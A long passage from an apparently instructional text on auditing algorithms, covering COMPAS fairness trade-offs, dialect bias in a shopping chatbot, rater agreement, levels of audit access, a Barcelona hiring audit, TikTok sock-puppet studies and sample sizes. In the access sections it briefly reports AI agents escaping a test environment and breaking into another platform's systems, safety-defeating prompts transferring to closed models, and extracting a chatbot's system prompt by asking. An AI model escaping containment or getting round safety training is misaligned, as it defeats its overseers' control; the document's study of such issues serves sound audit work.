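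The researchers then trained three predictors of their own on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions. Each predictor also performed reasonably well on the other two outcomes, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning that the choice of outcome mattered. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a well-known example of label bias, in which developers train a system to predict a flawed stand-in for the outcome they care about.

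A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. That would probably mean the real gap was larger. The manufacturer had a reason to predict cost, because the programmes exist partly to save money. But the software's stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs, so an auditor can fairly judge it by that goal.

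### COMPAS and two kinds of accuracy

In the health case, one measure was clearly closer to the concept it was meant to capture. The dispute over COMPAS is harder to settle because each side had a defensible measure of fairness. COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. By this measure, the mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people had scored above 4. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent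 of white people had scored 4 or lower.

The developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), objects in its *Response to ProPublica* that these error rates ignore the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company preferred to measure how often defendants with higher scores reoffended. On ProPublica's own figures, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores did so. A judge could therefore read a score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

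Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool like COMPAS generally can't satisfy both sides. Imagine two groups of 100 people. In Group A 50 people go on to reoffend, and in Group B only 20 do. The table gives results for Group A and for two possible ways of scoring Group B:

| | Group A | Group B, matching A on predictive value | Group B, matching A on error rates |
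|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Reoffend and had a high score | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Don't reoffend but had a high score | 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Share of high scores that were right | 30/50 = **60%** | 12/20 = **60%** | 12/44 = **27%** |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 20/50 = **40%** | 8/80 = **10%** | 32/80 = **40%** |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 20/50 = **40%** | 8/20 = **40%** | 8/20 = **40%** |

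If high scores are right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, Group A's 30 correct high scores come with 20 mistaken ones, so 20 of the 50 people who don't reoffend are scored as high risk. Group B's 12 correct high scores come with 8 mistaken ones, so 8 of the 80 people who don't reoffend are scored as high risk. A person who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high score in Group A. The tool could equalise these error rates by scoring more people in Group B as high risk, but then a high score there would be right only 27 per cent of the time.

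Chouldechova expresses the constraint as an equation:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high scores that were right, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders with a low score. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. All three measures can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes, the tool makes no false positives. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar proof for scores with no cut-off.

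Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were really arguing about values. Equal predictive value matters most to a judge who has to interpret a score, while equal error rates matter more to defendants who would not have reoffended. An auditor worried about needless detention should probably lead with the false positive rate, because it concerns the people harmed. But she should publish the base rates beside it, since a gap in false positive rates doesn't by itself prove that the tool scored similar people differently.

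She could also apply the impact ratio, which would give a third answer. From ProPublica's counts, she would calculate that 41 per cent of Black defendants and 65 per cent of white defendants received a low score, a ratio of 0.63. This is far below four-fifths, but Chouldechova considers equal rates of low scores hard to justify as a goal when predicting reoffending.

All these figures count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing explains part of the difference in base rates, and neither side's measure would reveal this. ProPublica's data also contained a processing error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding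 holds up better than the figures that support Northpointe's.

### Measuring worse service in a chatbot

An auditor can count the decisions that courts and employers record, but a chatbot produces free text, so someone has to judge whether each answer is good. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* sets out five steps for doing this: choose the chatbot, collect realistic prompts, rewrite them in different dialects, collect the answers, and compare their quality. The researchers tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

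They started with example questions that Amazon had published. They used a rule-based program called Multi-VALUE, which draws on linguists' records of English dialects, to rewrite the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts, including those in standard American English.

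The researchers defined good service by what Rufus is for. They marked an answer as incorrect if it was factually wrong or, for a question about a particular product, if it did not point to the relevant text on the product's page. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information. Another chatbot would need a different definition, since a tutoring chatbot that refuses to give a pupil the answer may be working as intended.

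Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard American ones. Much of the problem came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions wrong (69 per cent), typically by searching for other products, but only 6 of 108 (6 per cent) when the verb was included. This finding is more useful than a general bias score because it gives Amazon something specific to fix.

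The prompts came from a program, though, not from people who speak these dialects. Many of the Chicano English versions were identical to the standard ones, so the audit had little chance of finding a difference for that dialect. The researchers accept that results from such prompts are evidence of bias against text in a dialect, not necessarily against the people who speak it.

They still prefer these prompts to some existing data. Earlier researchers had used pairs of tweets in which crowdworkers "translated" African American English into standard English. Workers were asked to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, but some also removed swear words. In over 10 per cent of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the translation, so a model that reacted badly to swearing would have looked biased against the dialect.

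### Scoring guides and human raters

Whoever grades the answers needs a written guide. Wallach and colleagues recommend that it describe the concept, define each thing to look for, and give examples and counterexamples. A guide for Rufus might instruct raters to mark an answer as wrong if the customer asked about one jacket and the chatbot listed others. A counterexample might be an answer that confirms the jacket is washable and then suggests a detergent, because the answer is correct even though the suggestion is irritating.

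The choice of raters also affects the result. Crowdworkers are usually cheapest but may need more training. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns in language, and people who speak the dialect may notice condescension that others miss. Before the main study, the auditor should run a pilot to find where the guide is ambiguous.

She should also have at least two people grade some of the same answers independently, to see how far they agree. Simple percentages can flatter the raters. Suppose each of two raters fails 10 answers out of 100, but they fail the same answer only 5 times. They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, because both of them pass 85. If they had each picked 10 answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

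Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

An agreement score of 0.44 is well below the perfect score of 1, so the auditor should review the disputed answers, rewrite the guide and try again.

High agreement shows that raters apply the guide consistently, but they may all be making the same mistake. Mistakes are worst for an audit when they affect one group more than another. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with self-reported height on dating websites. Men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do, so the data overstate the height difference between the sexes however many profiles a researcher collects. Raters who find a dialect hard to follow could distort a comparison of chatbot answers in the same way. The auditor can reduce this risk by showing the raters every question in standard English, whatever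 version the chatbot received.

### Checking an AI rater

Human grading is slow, so many evaluators now ask an AI model to apply the scoring guide. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this practice using the same ideas of reliability and validity. Evaluators can check the model by having people grade a sample of the answers and measuring how often it agrees with them, but a high overall rate of agreement can hide a serious problem.

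Suppose a chatbot fails 10 per cent of the time in both standard English and a dialect. The AI rater catches every failure, but it also wrongly marks as failures 5 per cent of the good answers to standard prompts and 15 per cent of the good answers to dialect prompts. The measured failure rates will be 14.5 and 23.5 per cent, a gap of nine percentage points, even though the true rates are equal. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the rater would still agree with accurate human graders 91 per cent of the time.

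The auditor should therefore calculate agreement separately for each dialect. She should also have the rating model grade some answers twice to see whether it is consistent, and repeat the checks whenever its developer updates it. She can also run a small correspondence study on the rating model by giving it the same answer several times and changing only the dialect of the question. If the grade changes with the dialect, the rating model has the same bias she is trying to measure in the chatbot.

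## Choosing the system, the component and the level of access

An employer might fill a job by buying a recruitment platform built on another company's model, having a recruiter search it and leaving the final choice to a manager. An auditor who suspects that women are at a disadvantage could examine the model's training data, the model, the platform or the whole process, and she might get a different answer each time. The law doesn't always specify which of these to audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules for New York's Local Law 144 do not say whether a bias audit covers the hiring tool alone, the entire decision process or only part of it.

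### From the training data to the wider setting

An auditor who examines a dataset can learn that it contains few women engineers, or material that nobody should have collected. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who found hateful and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets. That finding is serious in itself, but it doesn't show how a particular model behaves, because developers can train very different models on the same data.

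The training procedure has the same limitation, although it can show what a developer was aiming for. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 counted an emoji reaction as worth five "likes" when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. An auditor who had seen the weighting early could have asked Facebook to justify it, but would still have had to examine people's feeds to show its effects.

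Tests on the finished model show what it does, but not what happens to applicants, since a recruiter might ignore its scores or read only the top ten profiles. The auditor has to follow the decision process, including the staff, to learn what happens to applicants. A fair process doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the staff may be correcting its mistakes and could stop. Looking at the wider setting, for example by comparing the applicants with the local workforce, may also reveal a group that never applied. Tests of the model can't detect this gap, and the model may not have caused it.

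### The model and the product

Researchers usually test a chatbot's model through an API, which lets software send it prompts directly. The public uses a website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes by sending identical prompts through each to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers used nine benchmarks, turned off memory and personalisation, and asked every question five times. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

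Some differences between a model's scores through the API and in the chat app were large enough to change an auditor's conclusion. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 per cent) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8 to 93.9 per cent). On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than in the Claude app.

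Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the public version used exactly the same model, because companies rarely disclose this. The gap between the two is therefore hard to explain, but the cause matters less to an auditor, since the API was a poor guide to what the public received either way. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but this can be true only if the auditor queries the version that people use.

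### Auditing the instructions

An auditor can also examine a single component of a product, such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types anything. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. A language model picked out relevant instructions, trained annotators screened them, and three experts labelled an instruction as problematic only if they all agreed.

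The researchers found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the products (38.6 per cent). One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Only 21 products (23.9 per cent) had protective instructions in all eight areas they checked, including privacy, truthfulness and preventing harm to users.

An instruction in the prompt to deceive users is good evidence of what the developer wanted, even if the model doesn't follow it. A missing protective instruction is much weaker evidence, because a chatbot may respond well to a suicidal user as a result of its training, and a coding assistant may rarely be used by one. The auditor still has to test the product to learn how it behaves.

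She also needs to know that the prompt is genuine and current, which is hard to confirm if it was leaked. Lin and colleagues found a second copy of the prompt for 50 of the 88 products, but the two copies overlapped by more than 70 per cent for only 22 of them. They attribute the mismatches mainly to updates and to differences in how much technical material each collection included.

### Copies and updates

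An auditor who can't automate her queries to a closed product can try to copy it by giving its system prompt to a model that she can query automatically. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* considers doing this for Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the education charity Khan Academy. Khan Academy had named the underlying model, and the researchers obtained what looked like the system prompt by asking the chatbot for it. But Khanmigo does arithmetic with a calculator that the copy would lack, so an auditor would have to disregard the copy's arithmetic. She could not make a faithful copy of Amazon's chatbot Rufus, because Amazon built it on its own private model.

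The researchers recommend checking any copy against the real product on a small set of prompts. This check seems essential because adding publicly circulated system prompts to API queries did little to help Wang and colleagues match the app. The typical gap between API and app, counting differences in either direction, shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

An open model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, is a less exact substitute for a closed model. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who used an open model to devise prompts that defeat safety training, then found that the same prompts worked on two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 2. The open model gave the researchers promising prompts, but they had no evidence about the closed models until they tested the prompts on them.

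Any of these results can go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, warns that companies often update their products without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. An auditor should record when she ran each test and on which version, and keep the prompts so that others can rerun them. When she compares two systems, she should test them at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did when they sent each question by both routes within seconds.

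### What each level of access can support

Auditors commonly describe their access as black-box, grey-box (partial) or white-box. Each level includes the ones before it. Access to documents, staff and operating data is separate, and an auditor can have it without being able to query the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim she could support | A claim she could not support |
|---|---|---|---|
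| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | The tool scored these women lower than men with matching applications | The tool would never do this to any applicant |
| Partial | Some additional information, such as the system prompt or the probability the model gave each answer | The company told its chatbot to hide that it is an AI | The model learned to deceive from its training data |
| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain the model | Brief retraining brings back a dangerous ability that the developer says it removed | Staff follow the model's advice |
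| Documents, staff and operating data | Design records, interviews and logs of past decisions | The employer shortlisted women less often than men for five years | The model caused the difference |

The term "grey-box" is used for different kinds of partial access. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view of a model's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access a business has when it deploys another company's model, such as logs, system prompts and records of the tools the model used, but not the weights. An auditor with those logs could reconstruct an incident, while one who can see the model's internal activity could look for signs of lying. Auditors should therefore list what they received instead of giving only the label.

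*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that nobody sees the whole of a complex AI system. A company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Outsiders rarely get access to much more than the outputs of the most capable models. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of little outside access beyond API testing, some private documents, models' written reasoning, versions trained without the usual refusals, companies' private assurances and one staff interview.

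### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she can prove that a fault exists by triggering it but can't prove there are no others. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, she can't tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter caught the request, which matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. A developer who knows the auditor's test questions can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

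With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. She can also retrain the model briefly to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety training.

They also suggest looking for concepts inside the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Without access to the model's internal activity, she can only collect examples of its answers. With access, she can train a classifier to detect from that activity whether a user has revealed that they are liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics, though the classifier might just be a poor one. If it succeeds, the model registers the user's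 politics but doesn't necessarily pander to them.

Some of the best-known audits, including Gender Shades and Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, needed only the system's outputs. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, reviewed studies of how platforms moderate harmful content and whether they favour their own products in recommendations. They concluded that auditors can sometimes produce meaningful results with very restricted access. In one study, researchers set up accounts posing as young people on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and measured how often and how quickly harmful videos appeared.

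Those researchers might have learned less from reading the platforms' code. Harpenau and colleagues note that such code is usually long and complex, and that companies rarely write misconduct into it explicitly. But they also found that studies of how much harmful content is visible can't establish why the moderation system missed it. A platform could help explain the misses by changing the system for some users and comparing what those users see with what everyone else sees.

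*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much access matters for different auditing tasks. The researchers trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Greater access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

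Access mattered far more in the task where the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditing networks given only the model's yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance, however many queries they made. Networks with access to more of the model's internal activity did better.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's inner layers averaged 0.90, while those trained on 100 conversations with access to one layer averaged 0.92. But the detectors with the most data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor with complete access could therefore get excellent results in her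 own tests and still miss most lies of other kinds.

These were simulations, and the classifiers in the first two tasks used only five inputs. Another method might achieve more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that both sides of the argument are right about different claims. An auditor who queries a product from the outside can often show that it treats two groups differently, but she needs much more access to vouch for a model's safety or rule out cheating by its developer.

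Similarly, Cen and Alur would give every auditor at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence about the system, and add more when the claim requires it. For example, an auditor can't learn a developer's intentions from outputs. They also show that a regulator's presumption about compliance affects how much evidence a company will volunteer. If the regulator presumes that a tool complies with the law until an auditor proves otherwise, the company benefits from handing over as little as possible. If the regulator presumes the opposite, the company has to provide enough evidence to clear itself. The stricter presumption seems right for claims that a model has no dangerous abilities, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

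Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could run their tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

Even on site, an auditor may not be able to investigate freely. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

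### Five years of shortlisting in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited this process for bias using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. She divided the process into seven stages and noted what was missing from the records at each one:

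| Stage | What happens | What the records lack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Any set procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to an analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | The terms |
| 4 | TalentClue searches its database | The matching logic, and the filters the analyst used, which could include sex and age |
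| 5 | TalentClue returns a set of profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst chooses a shortlist | The reasons |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on what happened after the shortlist |

Overall, men and women were hired at about the same rate. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, for an impact ratio of roughly 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant.

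Galdón-Clavell found larger gaps when looking at shortlisting for different kinds of job. There was no significant gap for jobs paying less than €15,000. For those paying €15,000 to €24,000, women made the shortlist 7.43 per cent of the time and men 9.45 per cent, a ratio of 0.786, just below four-fifths. The ratio was 0.829 for better-paid jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones. For part-time jobs, women were shortlisted slightly more often than men.

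Non-binary candidates made the shortlist 3.51 per cent of the time, compared with 11.89 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.295. The non-binary figure rests on 285 entries, of which about ten led to a shortlisting, and Galdón-Clavell treats the gap as indicative only. She also found nobody aged 55 or over in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Older people may not have registered, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

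The date of the audit would also have affected its result. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to close it. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18 to 9 per cent, so the smaller gap may partly reflect tougher competition for everyone.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of the model's output alone would have declared the system fair. Her evidence doesn't quite show this, because the near parity is between the people who registered and those who were hired, at the start and end of the whole process, and she never tested TalentClue separately. The hiring figures also come from the stage with the poorest records. She does show that a reassuring overall result can hide gaps at one stage and in particular kinds of job.

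Neither she nor the agency could see how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so she could not compare equally qualified men and women. The gaps could have come from who applied, how the platform filtered applicants or whom the analysts preferred. Since the analysts could query TalentClue, an auditor could presumably have asked them to run searches on matched fictitious profiles. That would have tested the platform without revealing its code.

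Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24 per cent of records lack the candidate's gender, but also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together would be nearly the whole dataset. She counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and says that 0.077 per cent of them were forwarded to employers, which would be less than one person. At least one of those figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

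Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing company, and used Eticas's own method. She recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers, a service that a company like Eticas could sell. The audit was part of an EU-funded research project, whose funding conditions limited the audit to bias. Her commercial interest and the inconsistent figures are together a good reason for someone else to reanalyse the data, though her commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong.

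## Building the test: inputs, comparisons and sample size

The Barcelona agency's records could show that women appeared on fewer shortlists for some jobs, but not why, because nobody had collected the records to answer that question. An auditor who builds her own test can decide beforehand what to vary, what to keep the same and how many cases she needs.

### Matching the design to the question

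Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, sort audits of online platforms into four designs according to their purpose:

| Design | Question | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering | Is something going wrong? | Booking.com users suspected that the site inflated low review scores, and submitted varied scores to check | Anything from anecdotes to systematic journalism |
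| Reverse engineering | Which inputs change the output? | Researchers ran pairs of TikTok accounts to see which actions changed the recommendations | Controlled experiments |
| Interface design | How does the layout affect what users do? | Researchers argued that YouTube rewards provocative comments by putting those with the most engagement at the top | Expert judgement, interviews and observation |
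| Risk-measuring | How large is the risk, and does the algorithm add to it? | Researchers compared how YouTube moderated comments on left- and right-leaning videos, allowing for hate speech | Statistics |

An auditor may need several of these. Suppose teenagers complain that TikTok keeps showing them dieting videos. Their screenshots reveal a risk but don't show how common it is. A reverse-engineering study might then show that lingering on one such video brings more of them. The auditor would then know to keep viewing time the same for all her test accounts when she measures how many dieting videos reach teenagers.

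Auditors make a mistake when they report the result of one design as if it came from another. For example, a finding that viewing time affects the feed doesn't prove that the feed harms anyone.

### Ways to collect the data

In the 2014 paper that named the algorithm audit, Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to collect data: code review, user surveys, scraping, sock puppets and recruited users.

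Auditors who review a system's code often wrongly assume that it reveals what the system will do. Behaviour also depends on the data the system receives, and some rules in the code may rarely affect its outputs. Code can also be hard to interpret. Expert programmers disagreed in public about how the published part of Reddit's ranking algorithm worked.

A survey doesn't interfere with the platform, and it captures real people's experiences. But people misremember, and they adjust their answers to look good. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates of up to 50 per cent in surveys where respondents felt pressure to give a particular answer. A survey also can't establish causes, because a group that reports worse search results may have searched for different things.

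Scraping means using a program to request pages and save what comes back. It suits large amounts of public material. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix, including "Visually-striking Foreign Nostalgic Dramas". The typical mistake is to assume that people see what the script receives, because a personalised site may show them something else.

A sock puppet is an account that a program or a researcher runs to imitate a user. The auditor controls everything the account does, so she can change one thing at a time, which makes this the best of the five methods for establishing causes. Its weakness is that the account may not behave like a real user's. Harpenau and colleagues note that the imitation is likely to get worse when a test needs more than a few interactions, and that platforms may block sock puppets they detect.

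Sandvig and colleagues thought recruiting users was the most promising option. Volunteers or paid testers run assigned searches and save the results, so the platform deals with real people. The typical error is to attribute a difference between two testers' results to their age or race when their accounts also differ in many other ways.

Researchers have since added data donation, in which users request their own records from a platform under European data protection law and pass them on. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used such records and found that users with the most personalised feeds watched 93 per cent of each video on average, while those with the least personalised feeds watched 84 per cent. The records capture real behaviour, but people may watch longer because the feed suits them, rather than getting a more personalised feed because they watch longer. People who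 donate their data may also differ from other users.

### Twin accounts on TikTok

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) used pairs of sock puppets in the summer of 2021 to find out which user actions affect TikTok's recommendations. Panigutti and colleagues, who cite the study as an example, advise auditors to settle the treatment, outcome, confounders and baseline before collecting data.

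The treatment is what the auditor changes. In each pair, one account took an action, such as following a creator, liking certain videos or watching them for longer, while the other only scrolled through the same number of videos.

The outcome is what the auditor measures. Boeker and Urman mainly calculated how many videos, hashtags, creators and sounds the two feeds shared. They repeated each test about 20 times to see whether the feeds became less similar.

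A confounder is anything other than the factor being tested that could explain the result. If one account had run from Germany on Monday and the other from the United States on Friday, nobody could have attributed a difference between them to the "like" button. Boeker and Urman ran both accounts at the same time on the same computer, with no saved browsing history. They also gave both accounts internet addresses in the same country, except when testing location.

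Even identical accounts get different feeds, partly because TikTok deliberately mixes in variety. To measure this baseline difference, the researchers ran 11 control tests in which both accounts only scrolled. On average, between 66 and 70 per cent of the videos differed. Without this baseline, an auditor who liked some videos and then saw 70 per cent of the feed differ might have reported a large effect that did not exist.

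Following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed. Liking videos and watching them for longer had weaker effects, similar to each other in size. However, the baseline difference between twin feeds dropped sharply around weekends, which Boeker and Urman attributed to software updates. They adjusted their figures to remove the drops but could not confirm the explanation.

For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated the experiment in early 2025 and got a different order, with watching first and following second. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the published code was incomplete and TikTok's pages had changed. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards.

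The researchers then requested the accounts' data from TikTok. The records matched the videos the accounts had watched almost exactly, but most of the records contained no likes or follows. The same thing happened when real people used the website instead of the app. Following may therefore have seemed weaker only because TikTok never registered it. An auditor should always check that the system registered the treatment.

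The new order also rests on little data. Most of the tests used a single pair of accounts, and watching reduced the similarity of twin feeds by only one or two points. Mosnar and colleagues report that identical accounts' feeds were 10 per cent similar, down from 35 per cent in the earlier study, but the earlier study counted shared videos and the new one compared hashtags. The choice of measure can change the result greatly. Under a strict comparison of hashtags, most feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. Under a looser one, they were about 65 per cent similar, compared with 80 to 90 per cent within the United States.

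### How many cases are enough

The hiring tool in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points, in either direction, in about 16 per cent of samples this size. This probability, about 0.16, is the p-value. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a gap statistically significant.

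A p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that the tool is fair. The data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 4 points in women's favour to 24 points in men's, so the auditor simply has too few applicants. To work out how many she needs, she decides how small a gap she wants to detect and how likely she wants to be to detect it, which is the test's power. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, a good approximation is:

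Number per group = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, and 7.85 depends on the chosen power and significance level. For rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385. A more exact formula gives a slightly higher number, so she should plan for about 390 men and 390 women. To detect a gap of five points (50 against 45 per cent), she would need about 1,560 of each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number required.

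Matched applications need a different test. A strong résumé tends to succeed under either name, so the two results in a pair are not independent. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer also reveal nothing about which name the tool prefers. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs in which the answers differ:

Test statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man advances, and c the number in which only the woman does. The table shows two tools that each advance 50 of 100 male versions and 40 of 100 female ones:

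| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 38 | 15 |
| Only the man advances | 12 | 35 |
| Only the woman advances | 2 | 25 |
| Neither advances | 48 | 25 |
| Test statistic | 81 ÷ 14 = 5.8 | 81 ÷ 60 = 1.4 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Tool A rarely changes its answer when the name changes, but when it does, it nearly always favours the man. Tool B changes its answer in 60 pairs, favouring the man in 35 and the woman in 25, so its ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

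*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this test on 14 language models. The researchers gave each model 24,024 pairs of job applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and asked whether to call each applicant. Each job advertisement had four pairs, which may get similar answers, so the researchers checked their results by resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs.

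With so many pairs, even a gap of 0.4 percentage points was statistically significant for one model, so an auditor should always report the size of any gap. Testing 14 models also makes a false positive more likely. If all 14 were fair and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. An auditor who compares 14 ethnic groups has the same problem.

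A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 14 models the threshold falls to about 0.0036, and two models with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041 no longer show a significant racial gap. An audit with a stricter threshold misses more real gaps, so naming one or two main comparisons in advance is better than testing everything and correcting afterwards.

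### Why résumé audits of language models disagree

Researchers have adapted Bertrand and Mullainathan's correspondence study to language models that screen job applicants, and their results conflict. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and asked eight models to rate each application from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women and ethnic minorities moderately higher than men and white applicants.

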